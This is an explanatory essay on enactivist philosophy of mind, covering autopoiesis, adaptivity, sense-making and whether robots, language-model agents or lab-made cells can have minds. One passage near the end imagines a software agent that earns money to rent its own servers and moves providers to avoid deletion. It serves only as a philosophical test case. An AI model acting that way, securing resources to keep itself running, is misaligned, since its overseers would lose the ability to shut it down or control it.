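# Autopoietic, sensorimotor and radical enactivism on life, mind and machines

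## What enactivism claims and why it bears on machines

Enactivism is a family of views in philosophy and cognitive science on which cognition consists in an agent's active engagement with its environment. On these views, seeing, remembering and deciding are things a creature does over time with its body in its surroundings. Enactivists contrast this with the more common view that a mind builds a model of the world inside the head and works from it. The name comes from *The Embodied Mind* (1991), by the biologist Francisco Varela, the philosopher Evan Thompson and the psychologist Eleanor Rosch. Three main strands have developed since, and their proponents disagree about whether only living things can have minds. Most of what an enactivist can say about software and robots depends on their answer to that question.

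### Cognitivism and the reaction to it

Varela, Thompson and Rosch argued against cognitivism, the view that thinking is computation over internal representations. On this view, the senses deliver signals, the brain converts them into symbols that stand for things outside, and rules operate on the symbols until they yield a decision or a movement. The rules apply to the symbols by shape alone, much as the rules of long division apply to numerals. Thompson (2007), in *Mind in Life*, dates cognitivism to the 1950s, when the computer gave psychologists a respectable way to talk about inner states, which the behaviourists had forbidden. Ward, Silverman and Villalobos (2017), in their *Introduction* to a journal issue on the varieties of enactivism, trace its roots in logic to Gottlob Frege, who showed how to write a large class of inferences as formal rules, and Alan Turing, who showed that a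 machine can follow any such rules.

If having a mind is a matter of running the right computations, then what runs them hardly matters, and a computer could in principle think as well as a brain does. This position is a form of functionalism, the view that a mental state is whatever plays a certain role in a system, regardless of what it is made of.

By the late 1980s, cognitivism faced several problems. Its programs worked well in narrow domains but failed outside them. They were bad at recognising things and controlling a body, which animals do seemingly without effort. Philosophers also could not agree on what makes an inner state represent anything. Meanwhile, other approaches were producing results. Connectionists trained networks of simple neuron-like units, in which no single unit has to represent anything in particular. Dynamical systems theorists described cognition with equations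 for how a whole system changes over time. The psychologist James Gibson held that animals perceive opportunities for action directly, without having to reconstruct the scene from poor sensory data.

For Thompson, connectionism did not go far enough. The networks of the time had no senses or limbs, their designers fixed the inputs and outputs, and connectionists still treated cognition as solving problems that someone else had set. The complaint is worth remembering because the networks behind present-day AI descend from these. Thompson also takes up an argument from the anthropologist Edwin Hutchins. The first "computer" was a person who worked with eyes, hands, pen and paper, using notations that a culture had developed. Turing abstracted from all this, and cognitivists then mistook the abstraction for a description of what goes on inside one head, when it described a social practice with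 the human removed. The history is clever, but a model with a muddled origin may still fit the brain.

The enactivists' main claim is about what cognition consists in, so better performance by programs does not refute it on its own. Many of the older complaints were about what the programs of the day did badly, and an argument based on those complaints would have become weaker as programs improved.

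### *The Embodied Mind* and Brooks's robots

*The Embodied Mind* drew these lines of research together with Buddhist philosophy and phenomenology, the philosophical study of lived experience. It reduced the enactive approach to two points, which Ward and colleagues quote. They are that "perception consists in perceptually guided action" and that "cognitive structures emerge from the recurrent sensorimotor patterns" that enable perception to guide action.

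If the first point is right, seeing continues during action and depends on it. Someone crossing a crowded room steers by what they see, and where they steer changes what they see next. On the second point, such loops could add up to a mind because capacities such as recognising a doorway form over many rounds of moving and sensing, and the brain need not store descriptions in advance. A stronger claim followed, that a creature "brings forth" its world. Thompson's stock example is sugar. Sucrose molecules exist whether or not anything eats them, but they are food only for an organism whose metabolism can use them.

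In the blog post *The Enactive Approach*, Thompson specifies the kind of representation that the book rejected as a structure inside the system that gets its meaning by corresponding to things in an independent outside world. The philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini replied in the comments that everybody agrees that brains engage with their surroundings through sensing and moving, but that we still need to explain how they do it so well. Neuroscience's explanation, he argued, is that they build and use internal models. Thompson answered that "representation" often means only that something in the brain varies with something outside, as the firing of retinal cells varies with light, and that this does not by itself give the brain state meaning. Piccinini then proposed that a neural state represents a fact when it carries information about that fact and has the function of doing so in order to guide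 the organism. Thompson objected that this takes biological functions to be more determinate than they are. Both men had a point, but Piccinini still needed a secure theory of meaning, and Thompson still needed an account of skilled behaviour that explained as much as the one he rejected.

In 1991 the nearest thing to such an account was a set of robots built by Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Brooks had noticed that the most sophisticated robots of the day could not match the everyday competence of an insect. Cognitivist designers gave a robot a detailed model of its surroundings, kept the model up to date and had the robot plan from it. Brooks instead assembled his "Creatures" from many small subsystems, most of which tied sensing directly to one simple behaviour. No central processor chose a course of action. Activity in one subsystem could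 inhibit activity in another, and the engineers adjusted these connections until the robot behaved sensibly. The best known of the robots, Herbert, moved around the MIT laboratories, scanned surfaces for empty drink cans, picked them up and took them to a bin. On Brooks's account, Herbert had no plan, though an onlooker might have attributed one to it.

Varela, Thompson and Rosch gave several pages to these robots, including the can-collecting Herbert, as an example of enactive cognitive science, although many people associate the movement their book founded with the special status of living things. They admired the method, which put interaction with the environment ahead of detailed inner models. One can share that admiration and still think that Herbert perceived nothing. Herbert also had no stake in the cans, because its existence did not depend on finding one, whereas a bacterium that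 finds no nutrients will die. Brooks did show that some adaptive behaviour can do without a detailed central model. But Piccinini replied that some of the robots used representations anyway, though impoverished ones, and that the far more capable robots built since use the best representations their makers can devise. If he is right, Herbert is weak evidence about how complex minds work.

### Three strands

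Varela and Thompson's version of enactivism, which the cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo has done much to extend, is usually called autopoietic enactivism. Autopoiesis is the organisation of a system, such as a cell, that continually produces its own components and boundary. These enactivists want to explain all cognition, from bacteria to human conversation, and they start from the fact that a living thing has to keep working to stay alive. Some things in its surroundings help it to continue and others threaten it. An organism that treats them accordingly is doing what these enactivists call sense-making, and they think mind begins there. On their view, a mind therefore needs a self-maintaining system that would decay if its activity stopped, and that can regulate itself according to whether things are going well or badly for it.

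The thesis behind this is life-mind continuity, which Thompson gave its standard wording in 2007. He writes that "where there is life there is mind", and that "mind in its most articulated forms belongs to life". The features of form and organisation that distinguish minds are, he says, "an enriched version of those fundamental to life". The first clause makes life sufficient for some minimal sort of mind, which implies nothing about machines. The second counts against machine minds, because anything with the enriched organisation must also have the basic one. But Thompson is describing an organisation rather than a list of chemicals, so an artificial system that had that organisation would seem, on this wording, to count as living.

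Sensorimotor enactivists have a narrower aim. The psychologist Kevin O'Regan and the philosophers Alva Noë and Susan Hurley wanted to explain perceptual experience, including why seeing differs from hearing and how a person can see a whole tomato when only its front faces them. For Noë, the chief problem about the mind is presence, the fact that the world shows up for us at all. They explain perception through sensorimotor contingencies, the regular ways in which sensory stimulation changes when the perceiver moves. On this view, you see the whole tomato because you grasp, without working it out, how a step to one side would bring more of it into view. A perceiver therefore needs a body that can move and sense, and a practical mastery of these regularities. Sensorimotor enactivists disagree about whether it must also be alive. Ward and colleagues report that Noë leaves some preconditions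 of consciousness to the autopoietic enactivists, while O'Regan offers a theory of consciousness itself and holds that a machine without biological life could be conscious.

The philosophers Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin defend radical enactivism. They think other enactivists have kept too much of the cognitivism they meant to reject. If a perceiver must know the sensorimotor regularities, a cognitivist can describe that knowledge as a set of inner rules. Saying that a bacterium "values" sugar suggests that it makes judgments. Hutto and Myin want to explain basic minds, which are directed at things in the world without representing them as being a certain way. Such a mind needs a pattern of interaction with its environment that has the right history, both in evolution and in the creature's own past. Thoughts that can be true or false arrive later, with language and shared social practices. Their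 theory does not include strong life-mind continuity, so it is unclear at first sight how they would judge a machine with a long history of its own.

According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Enactivism*, adherents of all three varieties look to living systems to understand minds, but one can do this without holding that only living things can have minds. Ward argues in *What Is Enactivism?* (2026) that using "enactivism" as an umbrella term distorts the original approach, in which the continuity of life and mind was a central commitment.

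### Parts of a mind and supports for it

The claim that a mind "needs" a living body can mean either that the body is an enabling condition, which helps bring the mind about, or that it is a constitutive condition, which is part of what the mind is. A stone arch bridge has conditions of both kinds. One team of builders may need a wooden scaffold to hold the stones during construction, but the scaffold is only an enabling condition because it isn't part of the bridge. Another team might use a crane instead. The stones are a constitutive condition. Builders could choose brick over stone, but whatever technique they use, an arch must have blocks that press against one another in a curve.

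The scaffold comparison fails in one respect, because a scaffold comes down when the work is finished, while many enabling conditions have to last. Di Paolo and Thompson (2012), in a handbook chapter also titled *The Enactive Approach*, use the example of an air-conditioned room. Turning the thermostat changes the temperature, which is a contextual effect. Pulling the plug stops the temperature from being regulated, so the power supply is an enabling condition for as long as the machine runs. They take the distinction from De Jaegher, Di Paolo and Gallagher, who separated contextual, enabling and constitutive roles for social interaction in *Can social interaction constitute social cognition?*

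Cognitivists and enactivists agree that a living body enables a human mind, since thinking stops soon after the heart does. Di Paolo and Thompson hold the stronger view that cognition depends constitutively on the living body. If life only enables minds, an engineer might find something else to support one, but if life is part of what a mind is, a lifeless machine lacks that part however well it performs.

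Experiments will not easily decide between these. Thompson (2025), in *Enaction as the bringing forth of worlds*, cites work by Mark Wexler in which people judged depth and shape differently when they produced a movement themselves than when they underwent the same movement passively. Thompson takes this to support the idea that action helps constitute what we perceive. The result shows that self-produced movement affects perception, but it could do so through an enabling or contextual influence alone. The case for a constitutive role has to come from a theory of what perceiving is, and the same is true for life and mind.

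### Thinking, perceiving and feeling

The question "Could a machine have a mind?" combines the questions of whether it could think, whether it could perceive, and whether it could feel. Cognitivists themselves had to separate thinking from feeling. In 1987 the linguist Ray Jackendoff, whom Thompson credits with the clearest statement of the difficulty, pointed out that explaining how a brain can reason is a different problem from explaining how it can have experiences. A complete computational account of reasoning would not explain how the computations relate to what a person experiences.

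Machines solve problems that people solve by thinking. Di Paolo and Thompson accept that abstract problem solving exists, but they hold that it presupposes the more basic activity of sense-making, so on their view a correct solution is not enough to show that a thinker produced it. Hutto and Myin would ask about the social practices that give thoughts their content.

Perceiving is the most ambiguous of the three. In one sense Herbert perceived cans, because light from a can altered what its arm did next. Sensorimotor enactivists are interested in another sense, in which perceiving a can means that the can looks some way to you. A robot might perceive in the first sense without perceiving in the second.

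Feeling includes pain, mood and any other state that there is something it is like to be in. People who find mind in every living cell need not find feeling there too. Stapleton, quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, writes that an autopoietic enactivist is not committed to the view that a bacterium experiences the value things have for it. Radical enactivists likewise allow that a creature's cognition may be directed at the world while the creature feels nothing. O'Regan holds that perception needs extra ingredients to become conscious, including some sense of self. Answering one of the three questions therefore does not settle the others, for machines or for bacteria.

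Suppose engineers build a robot whose dealings with the world match a person's. It walks through a market, chooses ripe fruit by sight and touch, haggles over the price, catches a melon as it rolls off the stall, and learns from its mistakes over the years. It is not alive. It does not produce its own parts, and it can be switched off for a month without harm. A cognitivist would have no reason to deny that it thinks if it ran the right computations. Enactivists are in a more awkward position, because they locate cognition in the kind of dealings with the world that this robot has. What would autopoietic, sensorimotor and radical enactivists each say that it lacks?

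## Autopoietic enactivism: from self-maintenance to mind

An autopoietic enactivist would say that the robot in the market has nothing at stake. It picks the ripe melon, but nothing it does keeps it in existence. The argument that this counts against its having a mind starts with a single cell's self-maintenance and adds conditions until something like a mind appears. Critics have contested most of the added conditions, and Varela himself denied for more than twenty years that organisms have purposes before changing his mind.

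### A cell that makes itself

Varela and his fellow Chilean biologist Humberto Maturana developed the idea of autopoiesis in Santiago in the early 1970s. It offered a definition of life in place of the usual list of things organisms tend to do. *The lived, living, and behavioral sense of perception* (Netland, 2022) quotes a definition of an autopoietic system as a network of processes that produce components, which in turn do two things. Through their interactions, they continually regenerate the network that produced them. They also make the system a distinct thing in space by determining where the network runs.

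In a cell, enzymes turn nutrients into more enzymes and into the fatty molecules of the membrane. The membrane keeps the enzymes close enough together to react, and it lets some substances through while keeping others out. If the reactions stopped, the membrane would fall apart, and without the membrane the enzymes would drift away. A cell therefore makes itself, whereas a car factory makes cars and relies on other firms for its walls and machines.

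In *Life and mind*, a lecture in memory of Varela, Thompson (2004) treats three conditions as necessary and sufficient for minimal life: a boundary, a network of molecular reactions inside it, and the network's continual production of both itself and the boundary. Reproduction is not required, so a cell that could never divide would still count as alive. Purpose is not required either. Maturana and Varela called living things "purposeless systems" and classed them as machines, by which they meant any system that works as it does because of how its parts are related. On this early view, a cell persists only while it keeps making membrane, but it does not make membrane in order to survive.

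### Autonomy and precariousness

In *Life after Kant*, Weber and Varela (2002) deny that a multicellular organism is itself an autopoietic unit, because its body does not construct itself the way each of its cells does. Varela had already introduced a wider notion, autonomy, in 1979, which could cover animals, nervous systems and immune systems as well as cells. An autonomous system has the circular organisation of a cell but need not make a membrane.

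This circularity is called operational closure. In *Horizons for the Enactive Mind*, Di Paolo, Rohde and De Jaegher (2007) define a system as operationally closed if each of its processes depends at least partly on other processes in the same system. The heart, for example, pumps blood to the diaphragm, and the diaphragm draws in the air that supplies the heart with oxygen. An operationally closed system can still depend on things outside it, as breathing depends on air.

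Enactivists now add that an autonomous system must be precarious, meaning that its processes would run down if the network stopped sustaining them. A stone arch fails this condition because its stones, though they hold one another up, remain stones when they fall out, whereas a heart outside the body soon loses the ability to beat. Netland describes the resulting predicament as a tension between closing and opening. A system that shut itself off completely would starve, and one that let everything through would dissolve into its surroundings, so an autonomous system must keep both tendencies in check for as long as it lasts.

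"Autonomy" also suggests self-government, which can mislead here. In *Mind in Life*, Thompson contrasts a cell or an ant colony, which determines itself, with a cash machine, which people control from outside. Villalobos and Ward (2015) point out in *Living Systems* that Maturana would reject this contrast. Pressing a button on a tape recorder triggers a response, but the recorder's own construction determines what that response is, and the same is true of every physical system. In that sense, tape recorders are as self-determining as bacteria. Di Paolo and colleagues mean something narrower by self-determination. A cell's activity helps to set the limits within which it will act next, whereas nothing a tape recorder does builds or repairs its own construction. They conclude that a system whose identity comes entirely from its designer can only follow the design, however lifelike its performance.

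### When self-production became a purpose

In 2002 Weber and Varela went much further than the original theory. They wrote that self-production is "already and inevitably a self-affirmation", because an organism that makes itself has a basic purpose, to maintain its own identity. This purpose gives rise to a second, to make sense of its surroundings in light of the first.

Weber and Varela took the framework from Immanuel Kant, who held that an organism is a "natural purpose", with parts that exist by means of one another and for one another's sake. Kant thought people have to judge organisms this way but cannot know whether organisms really are natural purposes. Weber and Varela replied that autopoiesis is an empirical theory of this circular organisation and makes purpose a real feature of organisms.

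Varela came to this view slowly. When Thompson pressed him by email in June 1999, he answered that he was "still quite suspicious" of purposes and preferred to talk of sense-making. By December he had decided that "in a funny way you do recover a full fledged teleology", or purposiveness. Thompson reconciles the early and late views by saying that the definition of autopoiesis contains no purposes, and that they arise once an actual organism deals with its surroundings.

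Di Paolo (2005), in *Autopoiesis, Adaptivity, Teleology, Agency*, argued that Weber and Varela had derived too much from self-production. A system either maintains its organisation or it doesn't, so autopoiesis alone supports only an "all-or-nothing" norm. Netland illustrates this with two systems, one thriving in a safe place and the other sliding towards a cliff. By that norm, both are doing equally well until the second goes over. For things to go better or worse for an organism while it is still alive, it needs a further capacity, which Di Paolo called adaptivity.

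His definition concerns a system that can, in some circumstances, regulate its own states and its relation to its environment. When those states are close enough to the boundary of viability, beyond which the system would cease to exist, the system distinguishes tendencies that will carry it towards the boundary from those that will carry it away, and acts on them accordingly. This turns tendencies of approach into tendencies of retreat, or at least brings them closer to that, and so keeps the system's future states from reaching the boundary while still heading outward.

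### A cell with numbers

Suppose that a cell needs at least 500 molecules of some component. With 500 or more, its membrane holds and it can turn food into new components. With fewer, the membrane leaks and production stops for good. One tenth of the components decay every minute. While the cell is producing, then,

next minute's count = 0.9 × this minute's count + new components.

If the cell has 1,000 and makes 100 a minute, it also loses 100 a minute, so the count stays at 1,000. In general, the count drifts towards ten times the number made per minute, so the cell will eventually die if it stays anywhere it can't make at least 50 a minute.

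A current now carries the cell to a place where it can make only 30 components a minute. After six minutes it has 672. After twelve it has 498, and production stops.

By the all-or-nothing norm, the cell was fine until the twelfth minute. Anyone who knows the numbers will say it was already doing badly at minute six, when it had fallen from 1,000 to 672. But nothing in the cell worked differently at 672 than at 1,000, and it would have done exactly the same things if it had been at 672 and climbing.

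We can now add a simple form of regulation to the cell. When its count is below 700 and falling, it swims in search of food, and otherwise it stays put. The rule first applies at minute six. For simplicity, we assume that the cell immediately reaches the best spot available. The table compares the unregulated cell with two versions of the regulated one, which differ in how good that spot is.

| Minute | No regulation, 30 made per minute | Regulated, finds a spot for 60 per minute | Regulated, finds a spot for 90 per minute |
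|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 6 | 672 | 672 | 672 |
| 8 | 601 | 658 | 715 |
| 10 | 544 | 647 | 750 |
| 12 | 498 | 638 | 779 |
| 14 | 403 | 631 | 802 |

In the better spot, a loss of 37 components a minute becomes a gain of 23. In the poorer spot, the count still falls, but by only 7 in the first minute, and it levels off at 600 without reaching the boundary. Di Paolo's definition covers both outcomes because it requires only that regulation bring a dangerous tendency closer to a safe one.

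Once the cell has the rule that makes it swim, an observer no longer has to supply the comparison between "better" and "worse". The cell now behaves differently when the count is 672 and falling than when it is 672 and rising, and this difference corresponds to whether the cell is on its way to breaking down.

A thermostat also responds when a quantity drifts too far. Enactivists answer that when a thermostat fails, the room gets cold but the thermostat stays intact, whereas a cell's regulation maintains the network that does the regulating. The boundary at 500 also comes from the cell's own workings, because its membrane fails there, but the example simply stipulates the trigger at 700. A real cell would get such a trigger from its evolutionary past, which is where radical enactivists look for norms.

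### The bacterium and the sugar

Once the theory includes adaptivity, only a system that is both autonomous and adaptive can engage in sense-making. Varela's standard example, which Thompson retells, is a bacterium in water where sugar is more concentrated in one direction. Receptors in its membrane respond to the sugar. The bacterium tumbles until it happens to face a direction that increases its exposure to sugar, and then its flagella, the whip-like threads on its surface, turn together like a propeller and drive it forward. The bacterium's sensing and movement therefore depend on each other.

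The can-collecting robot Herbert also had such loops. The bacterium's loop differs because it serves the metabolism that builds the bacterium, including its receptors and flagella.

Weber and Varela use the case to distinguish an organism's environment from its world. The environment is everything that physically affects the organism, and the world is that environment as the organism evaluates it from the standpoint of maintaining itself. Sucrose is food only in the bacterium's world, and Varela called what the world adds to the environment the "surplus of signification". On his account, this significance still depends on the physical properties of sucrose, which can serve as food only because it forms gradients and passes through membranes. A bacterium whose dealings with sugar ignored such regularities would not survive.

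Thompson's 2004 lecture condenses the position into five steps. Life is autopoiesis. Autopoiesis produces a self, meaning only a bodily individual. A self brings with it a domain of things it can interact with. A self with such a domain makes sense of its environment. Sense-making is cognition, at least in the minimal form of moving and sensing in ways that keep the organism viable. Di Paolo's paper appeared after the lecture, and the fourth step, sense-making, now also requires adaptivity. Without it, a bacterium might swim up every sugar gradient by a fixed reflex, whether starving or full. It would benefit from the sugar, but its behaviour would not depend on how well it was doing.

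The philosopher Margaret Boden objected to the last step, arguing that to call this cognition is to confuse cognition with adaptation. Thompson replies that on the autopoietic view an organism is adapted as long as it survives, so adaptation is a background condition of all life and cognition is the activity that maintains it. The disagreement is partly about terminology, since Boden could describe the same bacterium but call its activity regulation and reserve "cognition" for something more demanding. The substantive part concerns Thompson's explicit hypothesis that the directedness of minds towards things has its natural origin in operational closure.

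Thompson does not think that the bacterium has to be conscious, although the biologist Lynn Margulis spoke of "microbial consciousness". He argues that experiencing something seems to involve being able to form intentions about it, and that there is no reason to think a single cell can do this. A subjective point of view probably requires a nervous system. He adds that if even single cells were conscious, it would be hard to say how consciousness relates to the many processes that regulate a body unconsciously.

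### Whether it takes life to recognise life

Weber and Varela got much of their confidence about purposes from the philosopher Hans Jonas, whose *The Phenomenon of Life* appeared in 1966. Jonas built his account on metabolism. A living thing keeps its form only by constantly replacing its matter, so it is free of any particular molecules but always needs new ones. It has to achieve its own existence, and Jonas held that even the simplest organism is therefore concerned to go on existing.

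Jonas explained how people can recognise purpose in other organisms by saying that "life can only be known by life". Before people are scientists, they are living beings who strive, need things and resist being pushed about. Weber and Varela argue that this experience allows people to recognise a bacterium's movement away from a harmful chemical as purposive. This move from human experience to the nature of all organisms is called the Jonasian inference.

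Thompson argues that biologists need concepts such as organism and autopoiesis to account for certain things they observe. He holds that these concepts get their meaning from each person's experience of their own living body, so nobody could derive them from a purely objective physical description. Jonas imagined a divine mathematician, like the one Pierre-Simon Laplace described, who knows the position and motion of every particle. Jonas thought this mathematician, lacking a body, would see the particles but miss the organism.

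The second step does not establish the third. People first learned what heat is by feeling it, but someone with no feeling in their hands can still use a thermometer. Autopoiesis is a particularly awkward example for the argument, because Maturana and Varela defined it in terms of production, components and boundaries, which a mathematician could check for, given enough time. The argument is more plausible for purpose, since it is hard to see how someone who had never wanted anything would understand the idea. But even if recognising purposes requires experience, experience does not guarantee that people recognise them correctly, since they have seen purposes in thunderstorms.

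Villalobos and Ward (2016), in *Lived Experience and Cognitive Science*, call the inference anthropomorphic and think it puts enactivism at odds with the science it hopes to reform. They argue that scientists do not admit unexplained purposes in nature, and that Jonas knew his approach broke this rule. They conclude that enactivists should either give up the inference or develop a conception of science that can tolerate it.

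Two commentaries responded to Villalobos and Ward. *Sweeping Anthropomorphism Under the MAT* argues that the term "anthropomorphism" is ambiguous and that their own alternative, based on Maturana, is open to the same charge. *Phenomenological Teleology and Human Interactivity* says that Villalobos and Ward overlook enactivists' attempts to justify their claims about purpose scientifically.

In *Projection or encounter?*, Hverven and Netland (2021) give the fullest defence of Jonas. They point out that modern scientists excluded purposes as a rule of method, not because they had discovered that there are none. They also adopt Jonas's argument that anyone who denies purposes contradicts themselves in practice, since anyone who argues against them is trying to convince someone. And if people have purposes and share ancestry with every other organism, it would be strange for purposes to begin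 only with us.

Hverven and Netland acknowledge that the point about method leaves purposes possible but does not establish them, and that the point about arguing establishes them only in human beings. Common ancestry makes it unlikely that only humans have purposes, but we cannot tell from it whether purposes began with apes, worms or bacteria. To decide where they began, Jonas relied on metabolism and on actual encounters with other creatures. Hverven and Netland worry that he judged those creatures too much by how closely they resemble us.

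### Circles, arrows and candles

An enactivist could try to do without Jonas and claim that the organisation of living systems is enough to direct them at their surroundings. Villalobos and Ward (2015) attack that claim, starting from a point Thompson accepts. In *Mind in Life*, he quotes the philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty, who says that every movement responds to some stimulation, every stimulation depends on an earlier movement, and nobody can say which came first. The loop has no starting point, though an observer may choose one for convenience.

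Villalobos and Ward argue that such a loop has no direction, because a circle, unlike an arrow, has no beginning or end. The loop runs through both the body and its surroundings, and nothing about it makes the surroundings the target of the rest. Maturana accepted this consequence and held that for a living system, as a closed system, there is no inside or outside. Thompson starts from the same circle but arrives at a self that faces a meaningful world. Villalobos and Ward see this as an internal tension in enactivism.

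Villalobos and Ward argue that the bacterium's make-up, which makes it depend on sucrose but not on most other things, is not enough to supply the direction. A candle flame likewise depends on oxygen but not on nitrogen or argon, yet nobody supposes that it values oxygen. They say that if neither a closed loop nor selective interaction with the surroundings can supply a direction by itself, enactivists need to explain why the two together would.

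The candle may be a harder case than they suggest. The flame's heat vaporises wax, the vapour burns and gives off heat, and each process would stop without the other. This looks much like closure and precariousness. *On the naturalisation of teleology (2022)* raises a related difficulty about autocatalysis, in which a chemical reaction's products speed up that same reaction. The article cites such non-living processes as one reason to consider the autopoietic treatment of purpose inconclusive.

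Adaptivity is the natural reply, and Villalobos and Ward expressly leave it out of their discussion. A flame that runs short of oxygen shrinks and goes out, and no process in it responds by finding more. The regulated cell in the table does respond. Its dynamics also have a reference point that no observer chose, because the network stops if it falls below 500 components. This gives the circle a direction, away from that threshold. A cell also makes its own membrane, but Villalobos and Ward specify that their circle concerns how sensing and moving are organised, not physical boundaries.

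This answers the argument as they state it. But someone with Maturana's outlook could accept every number in the table and still see only chemistry, because showing that the cell moves away from breakdown does not show that breakdown is bad for it.

### Avoiding death and valuing life

In *The Normative Turn in Enactive Theory*, Barrett questions that further claim. He welcomes the attention to value but asks what sort of value the theory can support. He argues that whenever enactivists define their norms precisely, the norms are purely proscriptive, meaning that they rule out states that lead to breakdown but don't distinguish among the rest.

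If one regulated cell is steady at 750 components and another at 950, neither acts to change its condition, because neither is below 700, and Di Paolo's definition applies only near the boundary. The cell at 950 has the larger reserve. If both drifted to the poor spot and stayed there, it would last into the twelfth minute and the other only into the eighth. But this advantage only delays breakdown, and the cells do not act on it.

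Barrett also questions the step from precariousness to self-affirmation. Weber and Varela quote Jonas's remark that life says "Yes!" to itself. But the fact that a system will fall apart unless it keeps working shows only that it must keep working to continue. It doesn't show that the system values continuing, which is the point at issue.

The gap matters more as enactivists move from cells to people. If an adaptive system aims only to restore itself, any improvement is a lucky accident, and it is hard to explain why people create things or enjoy them. Enactivists could add positive norms, such as an aim to grow. But Barrett objects that if these norms did not come from self-maintenance, the system would seem to no longer be setting its own norms.

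Hverven and Netland mention Barrett's objection but set it aside. The most promising material for a reply comes from Di Paolo and colleagues, who hold that an identity arises wherever a precarious network closes on itself, at any level. A person would then have much more to maintain than a metabolism, and later enactivists have extended the idea to networks of habits. Barrett agrees that this enriches the account, but he reads each extra identity as only one more thing to preserve. A violinist wants to play better as well as to avoid losing the skill. The objection is less damaging to the claim about bacteria, which may require only that some things count as bad.

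### One organism or several

The account so far assumes a single organism maintaining a single network. In *From Autopoiesis to Symbiotic Entanglement*, Reynolds and Baedke (2025) use research on metabolism and on the microbes that live with a host to question this assumption, along with the concepts of self-production, autonomy and operational closure. They argue that this research shows how much organisms depend on one another in development, evolution and cognition, and that enactivists should moderate their commitment to autopoietic theory.

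Operational closure does not require independence, so an animal can be operationally closed and still need its gut bacteria. But many of those bacteria also need the animal. If each helps to enable the other, the definition of closure seems to place them in a single network, and the self whose survival sets the norms would be the animal and its microbes together. Yet a microbe can flourish at its host's expense, so what is good for one part of this self can be bad for another.

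## Which artificial systems autopoietic enactivism excludes

Thompson's claim that "where there is life there is mind" does not rule out minds in machines. It implies that a bacterium has a mind, but a robot might have one too, just as cats can be mammals even though every dog is one. To exclude the robot, one must also claim that nothing can have a mind without some feature the robot lacks.

### The missing premise

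Thompson (2022), in *Could All Life Be Sentient?*, supplies such a premise. The core idea of the enactive approach, he writes, is that autonomous sense-making is "necessary and sufficient for cognition". The exclusion comes from the word "necessary". Sense-making, on his definition, is conduct in relation to norms that a system brings about by being autonomous and adaptive. The argument against a given machine then runs as follows:

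1. Cognition requires sense-making.
2. Sense-making requires a system that is operationally closed, precarious and adaptive.
3. The machine is not such a system.
4. So the machine has no cognition.

None of these lines refers to life. Thompson connects them to life by holding that living systems are adaptive autopoietic systems, and that adaptive autopoiesis is the simplest molecular case of adaptive autonomy. He names immune systems and insect colonies as other candidates for autonomy. Both consist of living cells, so they don't show that autonomy can exist without life, but the premise doesn't rule this out.

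Froese and Ziemke, in *Enactive artificial intelligence* (2008), applied the same requirements to AI. They called adaptivity and constitutive autonomy (a system's production of its own identity) "necessary systemic requirements". They then turned both into design principles for engineers, which implies that they did not rule out an artefact meeting them.

Step 2 needs the most defence. In *How (Not) to Model Autonomous Behaviour*, Di Paolo and Iizuka (2007) argue that a robot may learn, and its designer may even let it change how it learns, but at some level the designer has limited how far it can change, whereas an organism helps to set its own limits. The contrast is less sharp than it looks, because every organism also inherits limits it had no part in setting. Di Paolo and Iizuka claim only that an organism's limits result partly from its own dynamics, and they do not specify how large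 that part has to be.

### A software agent in a data centre

Suppose a company runs a language model as an agent on its servers. The model reads a task, runs programs, writes notes about the results to a file, and reads the notes before its next step.

This arrangement contains a loop, since the notes affect what the agent does and what it does affects the notes. In *Genealogies of organizational closure*, Rubin, Roli and colleagues (2026) grant that memory, tool use and training on human feedback give such systems some circularity and regulation, but call the results "engineered approximations of closure". Information goes round the loop, but the trained weights, chips, cooling and power come from outside it. Taking notes does not renew them, whereas a cell's reactions renew its enzymes.

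A defender of the agent could object that closure allows outside support. It requires only that each process depend partly on another in the same system, and reading notes and writing them depend on each other, so closure alone may not exclude the agent.

Precariousness is a bigger obstacle. If the company pauses the agent for a month, the weights and notes stay as they were, and the agent can resume. The servers age whether or not it is running. The agent therefore lacks adaptivity too, because its activity does not maintain anything that could cross a boundary of viability. It may detect a shrinking budget or a full disk and respond sensibly, but its makers chose those quantities, and it does not fall apart when the money or disk space runs out.

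Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, reach a similar verdict about ChatGPT-like systems using three conditions for autonomous agency. A language model fails the individuality condition because its own activity neither produces nor directly affects it. It fails the normativity condition because it does not generate its own norms or goals. It partly fails the interactional asymmetry condition, which requires an agent to initiate and sustain its interactions with its environment. But they also criticise people who call the technology mere statistics. They call it an "interlocutor automaton", a library that talks, which can carry out purposeful tasks but has no purposes of its own.

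A harder case would be an agent that rents its own servers with money it earns, under a contract that lets the provider delete it if the payments stop. Its work pays for the servers, which it needs in order to keep working, and its files will be deleted if it stops. When its balance runs low, it moves to a cheaper provider. Such an agent seems to have closure, precariousness and adaptivity.

An enactivist could answer with Di Paolo and Iizuka's distinction between functional and physical limits. The agent's files are lost because someone's rule deletes them, not because they decay. Someone could remove the danger by changing the rule, without altering the agent, whereas nobody can exempt a cell from decay. This answer is reasonable, but it adds a condition to the published definition of precariousness, which requires only that the component processes would run down without the network that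 sustains them. Enactivists would also have to explain why the source of the danger affects whether anything is at stake for the agent.

### A laboratory-made cell

A thing can be both artificial and alive, because "artificial" describes where it came from and "nonliving" describes how it is organised. A cell that chemists assemble could be both, but making its own membrane would not be enough for it to count as alive.

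Thompson describes synthetic vesicles (tiny closed sacs) whose membranes promote the production of more membrane. These satisfy Maturana and Varela's definition of autopoiesis because they produce themselves and mark themselves off from their surroundings. But they have no internal network of reactions, and so nothing like a metabolism, and they do not direct their behaviour towards anything. Maturana and Varela had held that any physical system with an autopoietic organisation is alive. Because of cases like these, several later researchers, including Di Paolo, concluded that autopoiesis is necessary for life but not sufficient.

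Suppose the chemists now add an internal network of reactions that builds the membrane and needs the membrane to hold it together. They also give the cell a way to change its behavior when it is heading for breakdown, such as swimming away from places where food is scarce. By Thompson's account, this cell is alive and engages in sense-making as much as any bacterium does.

| | Software agent on company servers | Vesicle that only makes its membrane | Cell with a metabolism and regulation |
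|---|---|---|---|
| Closure | Disputable: notes and actions support each other, but not the weights or hardware | Yes | Yes |
| Precariousness | No: it survives a pause unchanged | Only if the membrane decays without renewal | Yes |
| Adaptivity | No | No | Yes |
| Verdict | No cognition | Autopoietic, but neither alive nor cognitive | Alive and cognitive |

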